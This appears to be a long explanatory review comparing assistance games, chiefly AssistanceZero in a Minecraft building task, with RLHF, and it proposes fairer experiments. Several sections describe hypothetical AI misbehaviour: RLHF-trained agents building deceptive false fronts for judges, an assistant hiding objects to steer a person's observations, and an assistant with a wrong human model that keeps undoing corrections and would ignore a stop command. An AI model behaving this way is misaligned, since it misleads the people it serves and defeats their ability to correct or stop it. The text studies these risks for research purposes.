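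Repetition also makes the task less like ordinary building. By the third or fourth attempt, a participant knows where every block goes and may build in a more consistent order than someone seeing the plan for the first time. That could make the participant easier or harder to predict.

Each person also played with each assistant only once, so they had little time to learn its habits. The study could not show whether people would come to rely on an assistant or switch it off. People playing Overcooked learned to work around their partner's habits, so a longer study might give different ratings.

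### Fewer blocks, but perhaps not less time

Walking, looking around, waiting and working out what the assistant was doing took time or effort, but didn't count as human actions. A person who places 50 fewer blocks at one second each saves 50 seconds, but if they also spend a minute checking the assistant's work, the build takes ten seconds longer.

Laidlaw and colleagues do not report how long participants took in any of the four conditions. Their project page has full videos, at double speed, of two participants in every condition, but two people are too few to show whether the assistant saves time. The simulated tests give only indirect evidence. If the assistant had made building much faster, it and the simulated human might have completed noticeably more of the house before the time limit, but the increase was only 2.6 percentage points and could be due to chance.

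Other studies of assistance measure time directly. *MindZero* scores a helper by its speedup, or how much sooner the person finishes the task. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people controlled a robot arm that guessed what they wanted to do and helped with the movement. The method reduced the time people spent controlling the arm and improved their satisfaction, although they still had to correct the robot's fine-grained mistakes. An assistant can reduce the time a person spends in control without shortening the whole task. People may value either, and someone who can rest while a robot works may not mind if the job takes longer.

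Effort also includes attention and frustration, which are best measured by asking people. *Talking-to-Build* asked participants to rate their experience of the game and the usability of the interface after each task. On a scale from 0 to 4, the language-model interface averaged 3.36 for experience, significantly higher than the 3.00 for typed commands. It also averaged higher for usability, 2.85 to 2.52, but that difference was not significant. With only a single rating of helpfulness, such differences could be missed.

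### Mistakes and who repairs them

AssistanceZero made mistakes, such as building walls one block too high in one of the study's videos. The harm from such a mistake depends on who repairs it.

Suppose a house needs 250 correct actions and the assistant adds a row of eight unwanted blocks. The table shows how this mistake changes the measures, assuming each wrong block cancels a correct one in the assistant's share.

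| What happens to the eight blocks | House completed | Human actions | Assistant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay in place | −3.2 points | No change | −3.2 points |
| The human breaks all eight | No change | +8 | −3.2 points |
| The human breaks one and the assistant breaks seven | No change | +1 | −0.4 points |
| The assistant breaks all eight | No change | No change | No change |

In this example, learning from one correction saves the human seven actions. The last row shows a weakness of the measures. An assistant that repeatedly places and breaks the same block, as some PPO assistants did, appears harmless even if it distracts the player or gets in the way.

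The assistant's share can also hide other mistakes. An assistant that builds 26 per cent of the house without error has the same share as one whose correct actions amount to 40 per cent and whose wrong ones amount to 14 per cent, though the second would probably be much more annoying. The number of human actions would reflect some of the difference if the person had to make the repairs, but an unusually high count could also come from the person's own mistakes.

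An assistant can avoid mistakes by waiting, but a very cautious one leaves the person to do all the work. The SFT assistant came close to this in simulation, where it built only 2.9 per cent of the house and barely changed the number of human actions.

The evidence that AssistanceZero learns from corrections comes mainly from the participants' comments and the video. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report how often a correction led the assistant to repair similar mistakes, or how often it removed correct blocks. Both would be easy to count from recordings of the games, since the researchers know the blueprint. For example, they could count how many related mistakes the assistant repaired in the 30 steps after each time a person broke one of its blocks.

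### A checklist for testing an assistant

- Include a condition without an assistant. Each person should complete the task alone as well as with help, in a balanced order, because practice can look like assistance.
- Include an expert human assistant who has the same information as the program. This gives an idea of how much help is possible when the goal is hidden. Several experts would give a more reliable comparison than one.
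- Use goals that no assistant has seen in training, and keep them separate from the goals used to choose its settings. Laidlaw and colleagues used houses from the test set for all their evaluations, including the search for the best SFT assistant.
- Test with real people, and calculate beforehand how many are needed to detect a worthwhile saving. Let some of them use the assistant repeatedly.
- Measure the cost of undoing mistakes. Record which of the assistant's blocks the person removes, how long the repairs take and how long the whole task takes, and ask whether the person would use the assistant again.

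## Comparing assistance games with RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF and conclude that these games "can be a superior framework" for training assistants. They compared AssistanceZero with pretrained and SFT assistants in MBAG but did not train an RLHF assistant there, so their case against RLHF itself is theoretical.

### Why MBAG has no RLHF assistant

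The researchers explain why they left RLHF out. It usually treats the assistant as the only agent, whereas MBAG also has a human player. For language models, judges compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. The equivalent in MBAG would be comparing two single actions, but most of these would be movements, and it is hard to say whether a step left is more useful than a step up. The researchers also cite evidence that SFT alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF for language models.

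RLHF could accommodate the extra player without much difficulty. The assistant could train with a fixed human model, as the PPO assistants did, and receive a reward learned from people's judgements.

Judges can also compare sequences of actions rather than single ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare short stretches of behaviour, and KAIROS did much the same with videos in BASALT. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applies preference learning to conversations of several turns. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2017 and 2024 papers, but for other points.

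Longer clips would make judging in MBAG easier. Suppose the human makes an average of seven blocks of progress a minute, with Poisson variation, and a good assistant adds 2.6. AssistanceZero would average 2.6 if it built 26 per cent of a 250-block house over 25 minutes. A judge who chose the clip with more progress would prefer the good assistant to an idle one about 76 per cent of the time with one-minute clips, and 94 per cent with five-minute clips.

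The evidence about SFT in language models doesn't carry over well either. In MBAG the SFT assistant barely helped, so a further stage of training had plenty of room to improve it.

A more serious difficulty is that judges need to know which house the player wants. If the reward model doesn't have that information, it can learn to score clips wrongly even when the judgements are correct. Suppose 60 per cent of players in some situation want house A and 40 per cent want house B. In one clip the assistant places 15 blocks, and in the other it waits. For house A, ten of the blocks are right and five are wrong, a gain of 5. For house B, all of them are wrong, a loss of 15.

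Placing the blocks has an average reward of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 15 = −3, so the assistant should wait. But judges who know their own house will prefer the first clip 60 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives that clip a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher, and RLHF trains the assistant to place the blocks. This happens because each choice records which clip was better but not by how much, and because the model treats differences in the judges' goals as noise.

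A designer could give the reward model the blueprint as input, so that it can distinguish the two groups of judges. The model would still need other comparisons to learn how bad the 15 wrong blocks are. The assistant, which does not see the blueprint, would then be playing an assistance game with a learned reward. RLHF and assistance games can therefore be combined.

### One policy that learns and acts

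*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) makes the theoretical case for assistance games. It compares them with "reward learning", in which one module works out what the human wants and another then pursues it. Rohin Shah, the lead author and a BASALT organiser, explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL.

In his main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. Suppose she will be home in an hour, the crust takes an hour and the filling takes half an hour. A robot that has to learn the goal before it acts waits for Alice, asks her, and finishes after two and a half hours. A robot that guesses immediately finishes after an hour and a half, but the filling is right only one time in three. A robot in an assistance game makes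 the crust first, asks Alice when she comes home, and has the right pie ready after an hour and a half.

The third robot can make this plan because it expects to learn more later. Shah said that alternating between the two modules would not achieve the same thing, because neither takes the other into account.

He described two further benefits of an assistant that learns and plans at the same time. First, it can ask only questions that matter for what it is likely to do. A robot that only tries to learn all of Alice's preferences might ask where she would hide if Martians landed. Second, the assistant can learn from what people do during the task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a reward-learning robot would watch her bake the whole pie and help only next time.

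Reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with separate phases for communication and action. Allowing the two to mix cannot make the best possible assistant worse, because it can still communicate first and act afterwards. But this argument assumes an optimal assistant, and Shah acknowledged that finding one is computationally intractable in general. The argument therefore gives designers a goal but does not establish which training method gets closest to it.

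Laidlaw and colleagues apply the same argument to RLHF, saying that training a model to produce highly rated single replies discourages it from asking questions or hedging. Suppose the assistant's best guess at a request is right 60 per cent of the time, and judges score a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and a clarifying question 0.2, because the question has not solved anything yet. If training rewards each reply separately, the assistant learns to guess, since guessing scores 0.6 on average. If the reward also covers the next turn, and asking leads to a right answer worth 0.9 after a deduction for the interruption, the assistant learns to ask.

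This objection is weaker in 2026 than it was against the original form of RLHF, because methods such as CollabLLM and the work by Shani and colleagues train language models over several turns of conversation. An assistant trained this way, like the one in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, has a reason to ask questions, even if nobody describes its training as an assistance game.

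Shah drew a distinction on TalkRL that explains how this is possible. Learning from human feedback is a way of training a system, while assistance describes what the system does once it is running. Human feedback could therefore train an assistant that infers the goal as it works. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of experiment:

| Reward during training | Goal given or the same every time | Assistant infers the goal as it works |
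|---|---|---|
| Computed from the exact goal | PPO builder with the blueprint | AssistanceZero |
| Learned from people's judgements | KAIROS in BASALT 2022 | Not tried by Laidlaw and colleagues |

The most informative comparison would be between AssistanceZero and an assistant that faces the same hidden goal but learns from people's judgements (the bottom right cell).

### Deception and the source of the reward

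Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that RLHF can encourage deception, because judges may reward an action that only looks helpful. They cite two papers on this. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when evaluators see only part of what happens. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is about language models trained on their users' reactions.

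Suppose judges in a building task see each finished house only from the front. One agent builds all four walls, while another builds a convincing front, leaves out 60 blocks at the back, and finishes sooner. If judges prefer the second agent's house in 73 per cent of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives its houses a reward 1 higher than the first agent's, and further training produces more false fronts. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the judges prefer.

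In MBAG, the agent that left out 60 blocks would receive 60 less reward, because the program compares every cell with the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that assistance games remove the incentive for deception, since the reward depends on the true goal, not on human feedback.

That conclusion holds for the game as they define it, but in practice an assistant learns from whatever reward the designer can compute. If MBAG had no blueprint and each player scored the house at the end after seeing only its front, AssistanceZero would have the same incentive to leave out the back. RLHF would lose most of that incentive if its judges could walk around the house with the blueprint in view. An accurate reward is what protects against the problem, and either method could use one if it were available.

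Even an assistant with an exact reward may not keep the person well informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, studies games in which the assistant may have a reason to interfere with what the person observes. For example, suppose two kinds of stone look alike, and a player who can see both picks the right one 80 per cent of the time, while the assistant can identify it 95 per cent of the time. If the assistant hides the stone it believes to be wrong, the player uses the right stone more often, and the player and assistant both earn more reward.

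Such interference can be harmless, like putting away tools that nobody needs, but it makes the assistant's mistakes harder to notice. If the assistant is right only 60 per cent of the time and doesn't know it, hiding a stone makes the result worse and removes the player's chance to correct it. An assistant that can talk could point to the right stone and leave both in view. A designer could also forbid hiding things and accept some loss of reward. MBAG cannot show how an assistant would behave here, because the human can observe everything in the world that the assistant observes.

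### When the model of the person is wrong

If an assistant's model of the person is wrong, it may misinterpret a correction and carry on. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if people can correct it or shut it down. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) argues that errors in the assistant's model can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

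Suppose every house the assistant considers possible has walls at least three blocks high, but the player wants walls of two. The player breaks a block in the third row. The assistant gives two-block walls a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence. The assistant can only conclude that the player made a mistake. It expects a reward of 1 for putting the block back, so it does so every time the player breaks it. A command to stop would also fail if the assistant were certain that the player wanted the wall finished.

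A wider range of possible goals makes this failure less likely. The assistant could also stop when none of the goals it considers possible explains the player's actions. If players break a correct block by mistake once in 100 opportunities, the probability of breaking three in a row that are correct for every house on the list is one in a million, so it is more likely that the list is incomplete. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that a robot would typically lose confidence and choose not to act when it observes actions that are very unlikely under all its hypotheses. AssistanceZero has no separate rule for this, although its goal head can represent uncertainty by spreading probability over several block types.

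An assistant's model of a person can also be wrong about what the person knows. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) examines a person who repeatedly chooses between options while still learning which one gives the highest reward. In simulations, an assistant with the correct model of how the person learns improved results for all four imperfect learning strategies tested. An assistant that assumed the person already knew the best option and only occasionally failed to choose it could produce worse results than no assistance. MBAG avoids this problem by giving players the finished blueprint, but people who design as they build are partly finding out what they like.

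RLHF also uses a model of people, the Bradley–Terry model, and the example with houses A and B shows how it can fail. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also object that approval of individual outputs tends to neglect their later effects. But a judge who sees the finished result can notice that the wall is too high even if the assistant didn't understand why anyone broke a block. RLHF loses some of this advantage when it trains over several turns, because the assistant then needs simulated users, whose reactions can be as unrealistic as a simulated builder's.

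Neither kind of training guarantees that a network will reason about goals as the theory requires. A network can earn a high reward in training by using patterns that fail with unfamiliar houses or players. With AssistanceZero, researchers can at least check the network's predictions about the goal. They can take all the cells where the goal head gives planks a probability of about 0.7 and see whether about 70 per cent of them contain planks in the blueprint.

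### Training needs the right answers

AssistanceZero's training needs the blueprint for the reward and for correcting the goal head. People have no such blueprint for most things they want help with. Someone who asks for help with a difficult letter may recognise a good one but be unable to write down the conditions it has to meet.

Advocates can reply that the exact goal has to be known only during training. A designer can collect or invent tasks with known goals, train the assistant on those, and then give it to people whose goals are unknown, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with houses. This works only if the training goals are similar enough to what people want and the reward function covers everything they care about. The second condition is harder to meet for software than for a house that is finished by definition when it matches its blueprint, because a program that passes all its tests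 may still be hard to maintain.

If the designer uses a learned model to decide whether the assistant has achieved the goal, the assistant may learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as it can in RLHF. An evaluator with the full description of the goal should be harder to fool than a judge who has to guess the goal, but this depends on how well the evaluator can check the work.

Another response is to avoid inferring the reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to cause direct harm. It proposes increasing the person's "empowerment", which is roughly how much their actions influence what happens later, and measures that influence over many steps, while earlier work considered only one. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which shares several authors with that paper, appears in *Assistance games,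 assistive agents*, a list of recent research. This approach needs no blueprint or judge, but without an estimate of the goal, the assistant has less information to guide it when it could finish a roof while the player works elsewhere.

### People without a fixed goal

The definition of an assistance game assumes that one fixed θ settles the reward. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that this assumption fails for human values, for three reasons that make one another harder to overcome:

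- Records of what people choose cannot determine what they ought to choose. A person may pick an option out of principle, on a whim or because they misunderstood it, and the record looks the same.
- Some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, so no single function can rank every outcome correctly. A content moderation system has to balance free expression against safety, and any choice of weights sacrifices something important.
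- A capable system changes the world for which its designers defined its values. For example, an assistant that asks for consent may also win so much trust that users agree to things they would once have refused.

Assistance games address the first problem by assuming that a person has a utility function and estimating it from behaviour. Spizzirri replies that this assumption is itself a claim about values, and that it is false if some values can't be measured on a common scale.

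The argument is not a reason to prefer RLHF, because Spizzirri applies it to RLHF, assistance games and several other methods. He also limits it to specifications that have stopped changing in response to the people they affect, and says that a fixed specification is often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor from outside. An assistant that helps copy one house from a blueprint is such a tool. The objection matters much more for the hope, mentioned in Laidlaw and colleagues' impact statement, that assistance games could help control superintelligent AI.

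An assistance game can allow for a goal that changes during the task. Suppose the assistant assumes a 2 per cent chance at each step that the player has switched to another house. Even if it was certain of the old house, its belief falls to 0.98 before the next observation, so a few unexpected actions can still shift its belief to another house. This would help with players who redesign a wall halfway through, but not with players who have no consistent ranking of the possible results, because then no θ is correct at any moment.

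### What the building experiments did not measure

The researchers' claim about deception remains a theoretical argument, because none of the MBAG experiments measured deception. The assistant cannot speak, so it could mislead a player only through what it builds or where it moves, and the researchers did not look for mistakes that players had failed to notice.

The AssistanceZero experiments also didn't measure corrigibility as a safety property. AssistanceZero already had a reason to respond when players broke its blocks, because this was evidence about the house the player wanted. A test of corrigibility would include cases where the assistant is confident that the player is wrong, or where obeying reduces its reward. MBAG has no action for telling the assistant to stop, so an assistant could not learn to obey or resist that command.

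### A fair experiment

A fair test would give both methods the same house, player and budget, and would change as little else as possible. Three assistants would be enough to separate the main differences:

| Assistant | Reward during training | How it learns to act |
|---|---|---|
| AssistanceZero | Exact, from the blueprint | Search, with predictions of the house |
| RLHF with search | Learned from comparisons of clips | Search, with predictions of the learned reward |
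| RLHF with PPO | Learned from comparisons of clips | PPO |

Comparing AssistanceZero to RLHF with search would show how much the exact goal contributes, and comparing the two RLHF assistants would show how much the search contributes. Using only PPO for RLHF would be misleading. PPO failed in MBAG even with the exact reward, so an RLHF assistant trained with it would probably fail however good the human feedback was.

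All three assistants would start from the same pretrained and fine-tuned network, practise with the same human model, and train for the same number of steps. The two that use search would also run the same number of simulations per action.

Matching the human data takes more care because the methods use people's time differently. If players took one step a second, the 18 recorded games lasted at most 25 minutes each, or 7.5 hours in total. Suppose each method then gets another 20 hours of people's time. For AssistanceZero, people could record 48 more games to improve its human model. For RLHF, they would compare pairs of five-minute clips. Watching both clips at double speed and taking a minute to decide would take six minutes, so 20 hours would provide 200 comparisons.

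Two hundred comparisons may be too few to learn a good reward, so the researchers should repeat the test with increasing amounts of people's time and report how each assistant improves. BASALT's organisers paid nearly $5 per judgement, and at that rate a well-funded laboratory could afford a few thousand comparisons.

The two clips in a pair should begin from the same half-built house, with the same blueprint and human model but different assistants. Judges should see the blueprint. The researchers could train one reward model with the blueprint as an input and another without it, to test whether mixing different people's goals causes the error in the example with houses A and B. They should also collect new comparisons as the assistant improves, since a reward model trained only on clumsy early play may misjudge later behaviour.

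The human study could use the existing design, in which participants build alone, with each assistant and with an expert. That makes five conditions, or six if the SFT assistant is included. To detect a medium-sized difference between two assistants 80 per cent of the time with a two-sided test, the researchers would need about 34 participants. With 36, they could also balance the order of six conditions.

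Two more experiments would test the safety claims directly. In the first, researchers would train another version of each RLHF assistant with judges who see only the front of the house, then count mistakes at the front and back separately. If the argument about deception is right, these assistants should make more mistakes at the back than those whose judges saw everything. In the second, researchers would train AssistanceZero with a reward based on the same limited view, to check whether the protection against deception comes from the assistance game or from the exact reward.

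For the second, the game would include a stop command, and some players would receive houses unlike any in the training set, such as one with very low walls. The researchers would record whether each assistant stops when told to, and how many times it rebuilds a block the player has removed.

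## Judging whether the method scales beyond gridworlds

Laidlaw and colleagues call AssistanceZero the first scalable approach to solving assistance games. A method can scale in the number of possible goals, the size of the world, the realism of what the assistant observes, the length of the task or the accuracy of the human model. Such a method can also scale by finding optimal pairs of policies in larger games, whereas AssistanceZero computes only a best response to one human model. MBAG is far larger than earlier assistance games in some of these respects but hardly differs from them in others.

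### Earlier games and their sizes

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Malik and colleagues, reduced the computation needed to find an optimal pair. Earlier methods treated the human's choice at each step as a rule that gives an action for every goal. With ten goals and ten actions, there are 10¹⁰ such rules. Because the human knows the goal, Malik and colleagues could find the best action for each goal separately, which leaves 10 × 10 = 100 combinations. Their method also works with a human who is not perfectly rational, but its exact form still has to go through the goals one at a time.

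*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), by Woodward, Finn and Hausman, used a human model based on reinforcement learning. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, introduced CLIPS, an assistant that learns from both words and actions. For each possible goal, a language model estimates how likely a person with that goal would be to give the instruction, and a planning model estimates how likely they would be to act as they did. CLIPS then combines the two estimates with Bayes' rule.

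| Game | World | Possible goals | Human model | Evidence about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Small 2D grid | Fewer than 20 | Computed together with the assistant | Actions |
| Woodward and colleagues | Small 2D grid | Fewer than 20 | Reinforcement learning | Actions |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | 2D grid with doors and keys; simulated households | Fewer than 20 | Planning | Actions and instructions |
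| MBAG | 3D grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells | About 10⁴⁰⁰ | Imitation and search | Actions |

Laidlaw and colleagues give the figure of fewer than 20 for earlier work as a whole. They also describe the earlier games as small two-dimensional gridworlds, a description that omits CLIPS's household tests.

The number of goals is the best argument that AssistanceZero was a breakthrough. A program can store a separate probability for each of 20 goals but not for each of 10⁴⁰⁰, so MBAG needed a different method, not just a faster computer. AssistanceZero also helped people build houses that were not in its training set, whereas an assistant with a short, fixed list of goals can practise every one.

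The number of possible goals is a poor measure of difficulty. Suppose a person wants each of 1,329 lamps to be either on or off. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, yet the assistant can treat each lamp as a separate problem with two possible goals. AssistanceZero similarly estimates the reward cell by cell. MBAG is harder than the lamp problem because the assistant has to use evidence from some cells to predict others, such as the rest of a roof from its first few blocks. Results on unseen houses are therefore better evidence of progress than the number of possible goals.

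### A bigger world with the same clear view

If each of MBAG's 1,100 cells could hold any of the ten block types, there would be 10¹¹⁰⁰ arrangements of blocks. AlphaZero had already used this kind of search to master Go, which also has a huge number of states. Each of Go's 361 points is empty, black or white, giving at most 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements. AssistanceZero added a way to search when the goal is hidden and the partner is unpredictable.

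MBAG is still small by Minecraft's standards. A grid twice as long in every direction could hold the houses that Laidlaw and colleagues shrank, at their original size. It would have eight times as many cells, so each run of the network would need about eight times as much computation. If the larger houses also required eight times as many training steps, training would need about 64 times as much computation in total.

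The assistant in the experiments reads the contents of every cell directly, so the results provide no evidence about how the method would work if the assistant saw only what a player sees. It would then be uncertain about the building as well as the goal, and it might miss a correction, such as the player breaking a block behind it.

An episode can last 1,500 steps, but with a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 20 steps away counts for 36 per cent of its value, and one 100 steps away for only 0.6 per cent. At one step a second, the assistant therefore learns to be useful over roughly the next minute. That works in MBAG because every correct block earns a reward immediately. A programming task that gives a reward only when the whole program works would need a much longer horizon or intermediate rewards.

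The human model was based on recordings of 18 games with five people. It was good enough to train an assistant that helped other people copy a blueprint, and the study with 16 participants is evidence of that. But building a house with more blocks would not test the model in a new way. A task in which people plan, change their minds or explain what they want would require new recordings and probably a different model.

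### Theory for an optimal pair

AssistanceZero's results also don't show whether an optimal pair can be found in a large game. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the algorithms of Malik and Laidlaw perform well in experiments, but that nobody had designed a learning algorithm proven to play such games optimally. Their own game is simpler, with one reply per round, but its goal can change between rounds.

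Even this game has 10²⁰ possible pairs of strategies. With ten goals, ten human actions and ten replies, the human can assign an action to each goal in 10¹⁰ ways, and the assistant can assign a reply to each action in 10¹⁰ ways.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid checking them all by treating the assistant's policy as a list of exchanges, such as "if the human does X, the assistant does Y". For any goal, the human picks the exchange with the highest reward. A new exchange adds less when the list already contains good ones. Efficient algorithms exist for problems with such diminishing returns, and they provide the guarantee of about 63 per cent of the best pair's reward.

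The measure of learning is "regret", the gap between the players' total reward and 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. If the best pair averages 0.8 per round, the players' average will eventually reach at least about 0.5. In the main result, ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the upper bound on the gap per round takes 16 times as many rounds. It takes only four times as many if the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code in which a sequence of human actions tells the assistant which policy to adopt.

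In the proof, the human should rarely change how they signal their goals, and the assistant should adapt quickly when they do. A designer can program the assistant to do its part, but the guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm. The assistant must also learn the reward after each round, which a trained assistant in MBAG never does.

The running time is polynomial in the number of goals, which is practical for a thousand goals but not for 10⁴⁰⁰. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long tasks with one fixed goal for future work, so their theory does not yet cover a game like MBAG.

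### What AssistanceZero needed from its environment

AssistanceZero relied on four features of MBAG that other tasks may lack.

| In MBAG | In coding | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A fast simulator with exact rules | A computer can run the program, but large test suites are slow | Adding a message to the text is trivial; predicting the person's reply is not |
| Thousands of goals for practice | Available for exercises that come with tests | Someone has to write descriptions of tasks |
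| A reward that splits by cell | Rare, because lines of code work together | No obvious equivalent |
| Recordings of people whose goal is known | Code histories are plentiful but seldom include everything the programmer wanted | Chat logs are plentiful but usually lack the person's full goal |

Training would be much slower without the fast simulator. AssistanceZero ran its network roughly 820 million times during training. If each run were a one-second call to a language model, the calls would take 26 years one after another, or nine and a half days with 1,000 running in parallel. Conversations have far fewer turns than MBAG has steps, which would reduce the number of calls, but the simulated person would need a language model too.

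Search is also harder when the assistant can send messages. MBAG has about 12,000 actions, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages. A search could not consider them all, so a language model would first have to propose a few sensible ones.

Training the human model requires recordings of people whose goals are known. When a person in MBAG placed a block, the researchers also had the person's blueprint, so the human model could learn how the goal affects the action. A chat log usually contains only what the person decided to type. A designer could ask a language model to guess the rest of the goal, but its mistakes would become part of the human model.

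Gensyn tried to collect recordings of members of the public building in Minecraft with its BlockAssist assistant. According to the project's documentation, *BlockAssist (Paused)*, players ran the software on their own computers and built a structure it assigned. After each session, the software trained a model on the recording. The player then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and Gensyn's test network recorded the contribution.

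In its launch post, Gensyn claims that this kind of learning "scales better" than RLHF because it captures preference data automatically, and that it applies to any domain that needs tuning to human preferences. Recording people as they play should cost less than paying judges. But BlockAssist gave players a structure to build, while players in ordinary games don't provide a blueprint of what they want.

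Neither the post nor the documentation gives results to support these claims. The documentation now describes the project as "sunset" and no longer actively maintained. With BlockAssist, a company reused the method outside the laboratory, but the project provides no measured evidence that the method scales.

### A conversation as an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how assistance games could replace RLHF in training language models. The person and the assistant would take turns sending messages until the person ends the conversation. The state would be all the messages so far, and each goal would be a task description drawn from a large collection. A language model, possibly with extra training on real chats, would be given the description and play the person. At the end, another language model would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

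For example, the description might call for a week of vegetarian dinners for a family with a child who cannot eat nuts. The simulated person begins by asking for dinner ideas. An assistant that replies at once may suggest a dish with cashews, a mistake it could avoid by asking about allergies. The judge scores the final plan against the full description, so the assistant has a reason to ask.

Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest a version for coding, in which the goal is a set of tests. If the simulated programmer cannot see some of the tests, the assistant has a reason to look for bugs the programmer has not noticed.

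Much depends on how the simulated person behaves. A language model that has just read the full description may put all of it into the first message, leaving the assistant nothing to find out. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the assistant to have the most incentive to ask questions when a task is too complex to describe in one or two messages, so the collection would need many such tasks. The simulated person would also have to forget details, answer vaguely and lose patience, as real people do.

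The proposal describes a game but doesn't specify an algorithm for solving it. If an assistant learned to converse well by playing this game, that would support the idea of assistance games. It would be evidence for AssistanceZero only if the assistant was trained with the same kind of search and predictions.

### Deciding whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define a conversational assistance game and argue that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle interactions and goals expressed in ordinary language. Their alternative, REVOIR, needs no training. It uses a language model to reason about each decision as follows:

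1. The model proposes several things the user might want, and scores how well each one fits the conversation. In one set of tests it kept five possibilities.
2. It drafts possible questions and answers, and simulates how a user with each of those wishes would respond.
3. It estimates how good the final result would be if the assistant asked first or acted now, and subtracts the cost to the user of reading and writing.
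4. It asks a question only if asking has the higher value.

REVOIR also accounts for possible corrections. Suppose again that a guess is right 60 per cent of the time, so that answering in a single attempt is worth 0.6 and asking first is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong answer, and the correction reduces the value by 0.1, answering now is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, which is better than asking. If a correction reduces the value by 0.3, answering now is worth only 0.88 and the assistant should ask first.

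Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. Two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty, without estimating how much the answers would help, came close to REVOIR's accuracy when the first answer was final. With GPT-5.4-mini, however, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. With a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method tested that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct answers. Longer reasoning did not have the same effect, as GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification at its higher reasoning settings.

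The second test used ADAPT, a text simulation of household tasks with over 230 objects. The assistant might have to make an omelette for someone who prefers non-dairy milk and wants drinks first, without knowing either preference at the start. The score is the percentage of the person's preferences that the result satisfies.

| Method on ADAPT | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| REVOIR with examples of other people's preferences | 58.8% for people in the examples, 56.0% for new people |
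| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% and 49.5% for the same two groups |
| Model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions | 44% |

When given examples, REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model and scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. Its best version still failed to satisfy about two in five preferences.

REVOIR did best on ADAPT when it kept separate beliefs about different parts of the user's preferences. AssistanceZero also predicts each cell separately, so dividing a large goal into parts may be useful well beyond grids of blocks. ADAPT's scoring rule makes dividing the goal easier because it counts preferences one by one.

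REVOIR's results are promising, but its experiments leave out much of what made MBAG difficult. REVOIR asks all its questions before it starts the household task, and the simulated user leaves all the physical work to the assistant, so REVOIR never has to interpret someone's actions while working beside them. It also looks only one question or correction ahead, so it may undervalue a question that leads to a better one later.

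All the users in these experiments were language models. People agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic judge of answer quality in 41 of 57. This level of agreement is adequate for comparing methods that differ clearly, but it would be a weaker basis for training. REVOIR shows that the idea of an assistance game can guide a language model, but it does not use AssistanceZero's trained predictors or tree search.

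### Learning to infer goals without the right answers

*MindZero* offers a way to train an assistant without the right answers that AssistanceZero's training needs. A small language model, which in some tests can also read images, observes a person's actions and lists several possible goals with a probability for each. A separate planner or language model then estimates how likely the actions would be under each goal. If qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal gᵢ, its reward is

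R = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | gᵢ) + log P(gᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

The first sum favours goals that explain the actions and are plausible in themselves. The second rewards the model for keeping several possibilities open.

Suppose the model lists two equally plausible goals, under which the actions have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. Leaving out the prior, which is the same for both, the reward is −0.92 whether the model puts all its probability on the first goal or splits it evenly. The reward is highest, at −0.69, when the model gives the goals probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, as Bayes' rule would. The model can therefore learn sensible beliefs without seeing the true goal.

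This still requires a good model of how people act, because the planner's estimates replace the missing answers. It also needs a sensible prior, because without one the model could list every object in a house as part of the goal, and then almost anything the person picked up would seem to fit.

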